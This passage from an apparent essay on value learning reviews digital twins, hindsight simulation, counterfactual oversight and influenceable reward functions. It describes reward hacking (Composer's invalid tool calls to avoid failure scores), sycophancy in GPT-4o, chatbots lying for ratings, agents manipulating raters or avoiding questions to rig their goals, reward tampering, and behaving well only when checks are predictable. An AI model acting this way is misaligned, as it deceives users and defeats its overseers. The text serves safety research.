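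Plunkett and Greene (2019), who criticised the mouse study's analysis, agreed with Bostyn and colleagues that studying hypothetical judgments can't replace studying real decisions. This doesn't show that the real decision is always the better target. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge situations they have never experienced, which counts in favour of the live choice. But people in the lab had only 20 seconds to choose, and they may regret a choice made that quickly. *What we say and what we do*, a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, raises a similar problem. It found that people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real, and few of those people would want an AI to learn from that choice.

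The size of the description gap for a chatbot's reply depends on what the rater is judging. A rater who finds a four-paragraph reply too long is reacting to the same text the user would get. But a rater who approves of advice about ibuprofen isn't going to take the drug, so they have to imagine how following the advice would turn out.

### Simulating named individuals

The best evidence on the prediction gap comes from "digital twins", language models that receive a lot of information about a real person and then answer new questions as that person would.

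*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions, and they also filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in experiments. In the paper's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

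| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency on a retest. A twin built from both the interview and the survey scores 92% on this measure, but always giving the most common answer would score 75%. A better measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency the twin closes. The twin built from the interview and survey closes about two-thirds of the gap, while one built from demographic details closes almost none.

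A very good model could also predict a person's answers on a retest more accurately than their own earlier answers do. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time will agree with their earlier answer only 68% of the time, while a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. This would be useful if the target is the person's usual answer, but the model would also make confident predictions about people who have no real opinion.

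The same information didn't help with the economic games. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own second attempts. The description gap may explain this, since what people say about themselves may predict what else they will say better than it predicts what they will do with money.

### Unfamiliar questions and lost variety

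Twins do much worse on questions unlike the ones used to build them. An earlier test used twins of about 2,000 people, each built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's, relative to the range of the answer scale.

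| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with a language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person, and by no significant amount over demographic details. They helped more with the correlation, which measures whether a twin gives a higher answer when its human does. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order. An assistant that serves one person needs to get that person's answer right, so ranking people correctly is of limited use.

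These results used GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better, although stronger models have come out since. The correlations aren't corrected for inconsistency in people's own answers, so the twins' 0.20 may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer, on average, to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person (a distance of 0.175) than to the person's own (0.252). The personal information moves a twin away from the language model's default answer, but not far enough. Park and colleagues found the same loss of variety with demographic simulations, and using the interview and survey together recovered 57% of the lost variety. A target built from such predictions would underrate unusual opinions, the ones a model most needs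 personal information to predict.

The default answers are also biased. The twins rated people as more trustworthy, hiring by algorithm as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive than their humans did. An AI that relied on the twins to predict what people think of AI would probably overestimate how much people approve of it.

Twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly when their humans got them wrong. A twin of the rater with two minutes might therefore identify the study in Answer B as nonexistent and prefer Answer A. That prediction is wrong if the target is the hurried vote and right if the target is the vote after an hour in the library, but it is right only because the twin imitates the rater poorly.

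Good averages can hide all of this. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 classic experiments that the 2,000 people and their twins had both taken. In one, the wording of a question changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, which is fairly close. Yet among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) predicts people's personality scores from their writing, and finds that models often achieve a low average error by predicting scores close to what is typical of everyone.

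Wang and colleagues then chose an easier subject, how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. A person's party is obviously relevant here. The correlation was 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for the newer GPT-5.4, but it fell slightly between two versions of another model, Qwen.

The contrast with the General Social Survey makes sense, because that survey asks about politics, religion and family. People have lasting opinions on these subjects, which come up in a two-hour interview. The new studies and the classic experiments mostly put people in situations they hadn't thought about. Value learning needs predictions for both kinds of question, but a record is most likely to lack answers to the second kind.

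### Feedback after simulated consequences

A developer can try to predict what a person would say after learning how things turned out, instead of imitating their first reaction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) build this into training and call it hindsight simulation.

In ordinary RLHF, a rater who judges advice has to guess what will come of it, and the advice itself affects the guess. Let $m$ be the chatbot's message, $a$ what the user does after reading it, $s$ a possible state of the world, and $U(s,a)$ how good the result is for the user. In simplified notation, the rating depends on

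$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s P_{\text{user}}(s \mid m)\, U(s, a)$$

where $P_{\text{user}}(s \mid m)$ is what the user believes after reading the message. The chatbot can raise this value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Hindsight simulation replaces the user's beliefs with those of a world model, a separate model that predicts outcomes without seeing the message:

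$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P_{\text{world}}(s)\, U(s, a)$$

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. A chatbot that falsely says the first one does will get a good rating at the till. In hindsight simulation, the customer buys the television and learns from the world model that it isn't 8K before rating the chatbot, so the lie lowers the rating.

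During training, a language model served as the customer, the rater and the world model. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the finished chatbots. A purchase that met the customer's requirement scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable purchase scored −1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
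|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought, so no one could have told the chatbots apart from immediate ratings. A simulated rater given simulated hindsight was accurate enough to train a much better chatbot.

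Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot's message can't affect the world model's errors. They are right about the errors, but the message still affects what the customer does. If the world model always overlooks delivery charges, training will favour a chatbot that steers customers to cheap televisions with expensive delivery, even though the chatbot has no reason to lie to the world model about those charges.

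The shop is also an easy case because every purchase turns out clearly good or bad. Suppose taking ibuprofen with warfarin for a week has a 2% chance of causing serious bleeding. In 98 of 100 simulations, a user who follows bad advice to take both is fine and rates the advice well. To penalise the advice properly, the ratings in the other two simulations would have to be about 50 times as strong, which a five-point scale doesn't allow. Showing the rater all 100 outcomes together would help, but the rater would then be judging a statistic instead of an experience.

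### Slow judgments from a few people

Unlike hindsight simulation, which changes what the rater knows, another method changes how long the rater thinks. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow judgments that nobody had time to make. To test this, they gathered about 25,000 judgments on the truth of political statements and on rough numerical estimates.

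Predicting raters' answers is appealing because it saves them time. If a rater spent an hour on each of 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, the work would take 10,000 hours. Two-minute votes on every pair, plus an hour each on 500 of them, would take about 833 hours.

Whether predictions can replace most of the slow judgments depends on what raters learn in the extra time. Suppose that in all 10,000 pairs, the longer answer cites one study, and that 28% of these studies don't exist, the share Seifi and Seyfi found for references from chatbots. Every rater prefers the longer answer after two minutes, but switches after an hour if the study doesn't exist. In the 500 slow judgments, raters will switch in about 28% of cases. But a model that has only the text of the answers, and can't distinguish real studies from invented ones, will give every remaining pair a 28% chance of a switch, so it will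 always predict the longer answer. It will be right on about 72% of the pairs and wrong on every pair with an invented study.

A model that can look up the study would get nearly all of them right by repeating the rater's check. It would only have to learn from the 500 slow judgments that raters care about the result.

A model can also use some people's slow judgments to predict other people's, if it has enough information about each person. Park and colleagues' results give some idea of how well this might work, although their survey answers weren't slow. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, predicted 69.0% of answers from the interviews and surveys. After training on other people's answers to the same questions, it predicted 75.2%, but only 62.2% when it was given just demographic details. Other people's considered answers are therefore a poor guide to what a stranger would say, even on a question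 that many of them have answered.

### Turning a conversation into a reward model

A developer who needs to know a lot about one person can ask that person to explain their judgments. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a language model to do this in four steps.

1. The system groups examples of an AI's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person says whether it is, for instance, respectful, and why.
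2. The language model suggests which features the person seems to care about and which others they might consider. The person replies, and can go back and change their earlier answers.
3. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks the person to judge that one too. If $p$ is the probability it gives to "respectful" and $1-p$ the probability of "disrespectful", its uncertainty is $1 - |2p - 1|$, which is highest when $p$ is one half.
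4. The whole conversation becomes part of the prompt for a language model that judges new examples on the person's behalf.

In one study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a shared orchard behaved respectfully. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger. The conversation took 16 to 18 minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers compared several ways of predicting the labels.

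| Method | Orchard | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| The person's examples and reasons, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, but it was the best method only in the orchard study, where people disagreed most about what respect involves. In the car study, 30 plain labels did better than a conversation about six examples. The system used GPT-3.5, and a current model would presumably learn more from the same conversation.

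A more serious doubt is that the reflective system was predicting opinions it had helped to form. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the language model suggested features they hadn't considered, and they labelled the scenarios after that conversation. The reflective system also had a transcript of the conversation, while the version without reflection had to predict the same labels without it. Some of the nine-point advantage in the orchard may therefore come from changing people's opinions rather than understanding them better.

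Blair and colleagues see the changes as a benefit, because people in unfamiliar situations construct preferences rather than recall existing ones. That is plausible for the orchard, where nobody starts with a view on whether to collect rubbish before apples. But two language models that made different suggestions could lead the same person to different definitions of respect. The person would endorse whichever definition they reached, and the model that led them to it would predict it well. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to randomly assign people different suggestions and compare their labels.

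### What the predictions add

A predictor trained only on recorded judgments can't settle what those judgments leave open. Training a model on the made-up medicine record to predict "what the rater would say" still doesn't show whether raters care about accuracy or length, even if the model's output is called a hypothetical response. An advocate of hypothetical targets who relies on such a model has in practice the same target as somebody who extends the record with a learning rule.

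This circularity doesn't refute hypothetical targets, because the prediction is only an estimate of the target and can be wrong. But defining the target this way helps in training only if the prediction adds something to the recorded judgments.

Of the methods above, hindsight simulation adds facts about consequences, a model with a search engine adds facts about citations, and a reflective conversation adds the person's reasons. The conversation also produces a new recorded judgment that is fairly easy to collect. A digital twin adds whatever its language model learned from other people's writing, which is harder to assess. Developers usually also train such models with RLHF, so the models' default answers partly reflect earlier raters' votes. Peng and colleagues mention this as a possible source of the twins' biases. A developer who uses those twins to train the next model counts the earlier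 votes twice.

One can measure how much the personal information improves predictions by making them without it. For the General Social Survey, replacing the interview and survey with demographic details lowers accuracy by 12.4 points, so the information helps a lot. In the 19 new studies, the corresponding drop is 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues express the addition as a number of people. If predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with people's answers within each group, then even an unlimited supply of them makes a sample of $n$ real people at most as informative about the average as a sample of

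$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26. At that correlation, 1,000 people plus any number of twins can estimate an average no more precisely than 1,072 people could. At the median correlation of 0.028, the limit is 1,001 people. Predictions have to be even more accurate if an assistant uses them to determine one person's answer.

All of these measurements come from questions that people have answered. A developer can have people judge a random sample of the predicted cases, which at least makes the test questions resemble the ones the predictions are used for. But that works only for responses that someone can still give. Researchers can withhold the vote a rater casts after an hour in the library and test whether a model predicts it, but they have no vote to check a prediction of what the rater would say after ten years of study.

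## Checking predicted answers on a random sample

For judgments that people can still give, a random sample can help train a predictor as well as test it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed training a system on such a sample for as long as it operates. He explains this idea, called counterfactual oversight, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* and gives more detail in *Human in counterfactual loop*.

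### The procedure

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines every month.

1. When a question comes in, the chatbot drafts several answers and predicts how an evaluator would rate each one.
2. It sends the user the answer with the highest predicted rating.
3. A random draw then decides whether the evaluator will see this case. The chance is small, say 1%.
4. If the draw selects the case, the evaluator studies the question and the answer and gives a rating.
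5. The rating becomes training data for the chatbot's later predictions.

*Human in counterfactual loop* has the system flip a biased coin before it acts, but the order doesn't matter as long as the system can't predict the result.

The evaluator can spend hours on step 4, because the user already has the answer. If each rating takes an hour in the library, rating all of a month's million answers would take a million hours. Rating 1% of them would take 10,000 hours, and rating 0.001%, the share Christiano uses as an example, would take ten.

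### Why the sample represents the rest

Let $E$ mean that the evaluator would rate a decision as an error, and $S$ that the draw selects it. Since the draw is independent of everything that led to the decision,

$$P(E \mid S) = P(E \mid \text{not } S) = P(E)$$

Apart from chance, then, errors are as common among unrated decisions as among rated ones, and so are long answers, invented studies and any other feature of the decisions. A record collected before deployment doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. The factor $K$, by which a trained model could multiply a reward model's error on the judged data, is 1 for a random sample, at least until retraining changes the system.

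The argument holds only if the system cannot predict which cases will be drawn for checking and the draw does not depend on what the system did. If the system could predict the draw, it could learn to behave well only when somebody was going to check.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, broke the second condition by accident. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its Composer model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the bad score. If a model fails 10% of its tasks and makes an invalid call on each of those, the remaining examples show no failures. Cursor fixed this by counting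 invalid calls as failures.

### Responses that might have been recorded

The correct rating for an unrated decision is still a hypothetical response, but the conditions for asking are unusually definite. If the random draw had selected that decision, the evaluator would have rated it with the same form and the same hours to work in. Christiano says that the reason for really consulting someone is to give the predictor "a concrete experiment" to predict. The predictor only has to estimate what the evaluator will say if the draw selects the case, not what they would say in a strange alternative world, and the evaluator's ratings of selected cases keep testing those estimates.

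When decisions are chosen for rating at random, each unrated decision has a rating that only chance kept from being recorded. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters provides evidence about how millions of others would have answered. Inferring the missing ratings from the sample still assumes that unrated decisions have correct ratings, which a target made up only of recorded judgments doesn't supply.

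Rating decisions afterwards also helps with the surprise party, because asking $H$ about it on Sunday doesn't spoil the surprise. But if the assistant wrongly predicts that $H$ wouldn't like a party, there will be no party for $H$ to rate.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes a more hypothetical version. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not actually rate anything. In the hypothetical, he can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Counterfactual oversight uses only conditions that a developer can arrange, so the developer can check the predictions against real ratings.

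Arthur's choice of action can depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives any detour 0.995, because needless caution does little harm, Arthur takes the detour. Hugh could also refuse to give a high rating to anyone who crosses without knowing that the bridge is safe.

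Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur should become lazy rather than aggressively pursue a mistaken goal. The drug question suggests this is too optimistic, since a superficial evaluator rewards invented studies, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will find them. Christiano's remedy is to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would need Hugh's approval even to look for ways to fool him. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the proposal is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent this way.

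Counterfactual oversight also changed Christiano's mind about what human ratings are for. He had thought that training processes involving people were unlikely to be suitable as "part of the definition of correct behavior" for sophisticated AI, and could only provide helpful information about goals defined in another way. He writes that counterfactual oversight largely resolved the narrow versions of this concern, though many related issues remain open.

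The reasoning seems to be that a definition based on ratings previously did not cover unrated cases. When any decision might be rated and the system can't tell which, it can do well on the rated decisions only by doing well on all of them. Christiano therefore describes the learner as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly, whereas most researchers would say it is trying to solve the underlying problem with the evaluator's help. Both descriptions fit the same training code, and they differ only when the evaluator is wrong.

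### How many errors get through

If the draw selects a share $p$ of decisions, the average number of unrated errors before the first rated one is $(1-p)/p$.

| Share of decisions rated | Ratings per million decisions | Average unrated errors before the first rated one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99,999 |

If evaluators rate a random 1% of answers, there is a one-in-twenty chance that they see none of the first 298 errors. If the error is telling users that they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, and following that advice carries the 2% risk of serious bleeding assumed earlier, on average about two people will have had serious bleeding before an evaluator sees the first bad answer.

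A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose evaluators rate 3,000 decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a result would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

so a rate of about 0.1% remains possible at the usual 95% standard. That would mean 1,000 errors in a million decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean ratings, which at 1% means 300 million decisions. The calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same throughout, and a developer who releases a new version every five hours would have to start counting again each time.

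### Rare disasters and missing cases

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano states when this kind of checking is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. A system that keeps learning from its recent decisions should then fall short of an ideal one by a total of roughly

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can matter, $k$ is the delay before new data can affect the system's decisions, and $T$ is the number of decisions. The total grows more slowly than $T$, so with 100 times as many decisions the average shortfall per decision is a tenth as large. But if a single decision can cause a catastrophe, $\rho$ is enormous and the bound promises nothing useful.

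The bound has been proved only for a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano argues that something similar should hold for them. It also assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value. Christiano adds that even when each decision matters little, things can go badly wrong in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* notes that a system may behave very badly while adjusting to new circumstances. If it disables the rating process during that time, no later rating can correct it.

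Developers therefore need another way to prevent disasters. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) treats disasters as a separate problem and considers having a red team deliberately look for dangerous failures, but concludes that red teaming can't work on its own. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that finding extremely rare failures can take more computing power than a red team has, and that users may later search harder than the red team did.

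A random sample also can't include a case that never happens. The agent in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task never reached the trap during training, so rating a random share of its training moves would have revealed nothing about traps. The sample also leaves out options that the system rejects. If the chatbot wrongly predicts that evaluators dislike short answers, it never sends one, and no rating corrects the mistake. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit in training on preferences between a model's own outputs. Such training can't make up for good behaviour that the model rarely produces. Evaluators could also rate some rejected drafts, as Hugh can in *Approval directed agents*.

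### Fresh and stored judgments in training

According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations collect preferences once, using outputs from models that don't change, and train the reward model on that fixed set. Recent experiments suggest that fresh judgments work better, though none of them tests Christiano's procedure.

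Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the RLHF cycle four times, each time collecting new preferences on the latest model's outputs. In the first round, strong optimisation pushed true quality below zero on their scale. By the fourth, quality stayed positive under equally strong optimisation, as long as each round restarted from the original model. Adding new judgments to the old ones worked best, but using only the newest also prevented the drop below zero, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. Gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

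Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, needed fewer than 20,000 fresh judgments to match a model trained on 200,000 stored ones. Extrapolating far beyond their data, they also predict that a million fresh judgments would match a billion stored ones. Some of the gain came from other changes to the training method. In both experiments, a large reward model stood in for human raters, so the results don't reflect the effects of rater fatigue or changes of mind.

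In Asghari and colleagues' best method, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. The simulated rater sees only the pair whose outcome the reward model is least sure about, rather than a random one. This teaches the reward model more per judgment, but the error rate on the hardest pairs doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary outputs. A developer could use most judgments on informative pairs and keep a small random sample for measuring errors.

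Other results suggest that the judgments themselves don't always need to be fresh. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared training on responses written in advance with training on responses from the latest version of the model. On a test of instruction following, the first method won 53.2% of comparisons and the second won 83.1%. The same fixed reward model scored the responses in both cases, so the improvement required no new human judgments.

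Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trace much of the advantage of repeated training to its use of a separate preference model, which the simpler offline method lacks. When they added one to offline training, the offline method performed about as well as repeated training and took about 42% less time. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that one small model, Phi-2, got slightly worse when it trained on preferences between its own outputs at an early stage. Developers can evidently get more out of stored judgments than they usually do. But these comparisons measure benchmark performance, and stored judgments still can't show how often a deployed system makes mistakes.

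Companies that do learn from live use tend to select the data they learn from. For *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) refined Meta's social chatbots over 15 versions, and seven of the eight versions they tested on the public increased engagement. They removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each chatbot character to 3% of the sample and ensured that first exchanges made up at least 10% of it. These choices make sense for training, but the resulting sample no longer matches what users see.

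Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe Cursor Tab, which suggests edits as programmers type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept or reject the suggestions they see, so Cursor gets verdicts without paying evaluators. But Tab shows only suggestions with high enough confidence, so nobody judges the rest. Programmers also spend much less time on each verdict than an hour in the library.

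### What the evaluator misses

An evaluator with two minutes approves of Answer B, so a random sample of two-minute ratings would wrongly indicate that invented studies are acceptable. Sampling doesn't catch mistakes that raters can't see, so a sample of 3,000 with no reported errors shows only that the evaluators noticed none.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Those ratings weren't a random sample, since users choose when to give them. But OpenAI also tried the model on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Although some expert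 testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days.

The experts noticed something that users' approval didn't reveal, and more ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped. A developer can look for such differences by drawing a second random sample. Out of 10,000 two-minute ratings, the developer might send 100 to an evaluator who has an hour for each and access to a library. If this evaluator reverses 28 of them, the same check would reverse roughly 19% to 37% of all the quick ratings.

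## How an AI can influence the judgments it learns from

Giving evaluators time to research can correct a hurried rating, but not a change in their standards. Suppose a chatbot talks to the same people every day for a year, and its target is a record of their ratings that keeps growing. It can earn high ratings by giving answers these people already like or by changing what they like. If users who stop checking citations give higher ratings, training favours any chatbot behaviour that discourages checking, even though nobody intended it. Collecting ratings on a random sample of answers doesn't help, because even a representative sample reflects the opinions of people the chatbot has already influenced.

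*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the AI's reward at each step is Bob's rating at that step, converting him yields more total reward than doing nothing over any period longer than two steps. Training the AI to consider only the next step would protect Bob, but it would also encourage clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses trust only later.

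### Questions an agent avoids

An agent that learns its goal from answers can also gain by not asking. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which goal is right, and it already predicts that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its goal stays evenly split and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If baking cakes were easier than killing people, it would ask. An agent with a good model of people could also time its questions for when they are tired, or choose hypothetical cases that lead to answers that raise its score.

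Armstrong first tries a rule for rational belief as a remedy. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today. Similarly, the agent's expected future probability that a goal is right should equal its present probability, whatever the agent does. This rules out the example above, but not a variant in which the agent doesn't yet know which goal is easier. In the variant, a reliable source offers to tell the agent that "the right goal is the harder one". Both goals still have a probability of one half whether or not the agent listens, but listening lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the source. The rule therefore has to hold given any other fact the agent might learn, such as which goal is easier.

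### Which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this idea into two definitions. A learning process gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$, where $h$ is the complete history of what the agent did and observed. The process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*, which means that the agent learns its reward function only by learning facts about its environment. Write $\mu$ for a way the environment might be and $\eta$ for a rule that says which reward functions are right in each environment. Then the process is uninfluenceable if some $\eta$ gives

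$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but not which reward function is right given $\mu$.

In one example, a child asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

| What the child expects | Learning process | Reason |
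|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact. |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is one half either way, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Choosing a parent means choosing the career. |

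In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10, instead of asking the father and getting 1. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better for a future banker (10 rather than 9) and for a future doctor (1 rather than 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, some relabeling of its reward functions produces this kind of waste.

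An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent's goal is to win at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

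A record of ratings is usually riggable while new ratings can still be added. A chatbot that can affect which users give ratings, or their mood when they do, can influence what it learns, much as a child whose parents disagree can influence the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues describe a repair that makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it by telling an agent to maximise a reward written in an envelope. The instruction has three versions, which correspond to a closed record, an open record and a hypothetical response:

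1. **The reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago.** The agent can't change it.
2. **The reward that will be in the envelope in an hour.** The agent can write its own.
3. **The reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on.** The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

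The general construction replaces "if nobody had switched the agent on" with a fixed baseline policy $\pi_0$, which might be to do nothing or to ask a particular person. The new rule for which reward functions are right is

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

For each possible environment, we work out which histories the baseline policy would have produced and what the original process would have learned from each. The right-hand side doesn't include the policy the agent actually follows, so the agent's actions don't affect the result. In the earlier notation, the target is $J_H(x, C_0)$, where the asking conditions $C_0$ include the AI having followed $\pi_0$.

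In simulations, a robot replaces the child. It starts one step from the father and two from the mother, next to some money (worth 10 to a banker) and a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The baseline policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard robot does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual robot |
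|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot already knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the answer counts. In the second row, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them. The counterfactual robot neither needs to hear the mother's answer nor avoids the parents, because it acts on what the mother would say.

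The simulations are small, and the robots know how likely each combination of answers is. The mother's answer counts as correct only because the baseline leads to her. If the baseline led to the father instead, "doctor" would be correct in the first row. The repair moves the choice of whom to believe from the agent to the developer.

### A safe baseline or a fixed intention

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply the same repair with a "safe" baseline, a policy designed to influence people's feedback as little as possible. In their example, an agent gets rewards for collecting rocks, but its user wants diamonds and will correct the reward if the agent visits. The agent can also avoid the user or change the reward settings itself, and an ordinary agent sets them to reward both rocks and diamonds. The safe baseline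 is to walk to the user and stay there. A counterfactual agent predicts that the user would have corrected the reward if it had followed this baseline, so it collects diamonds.

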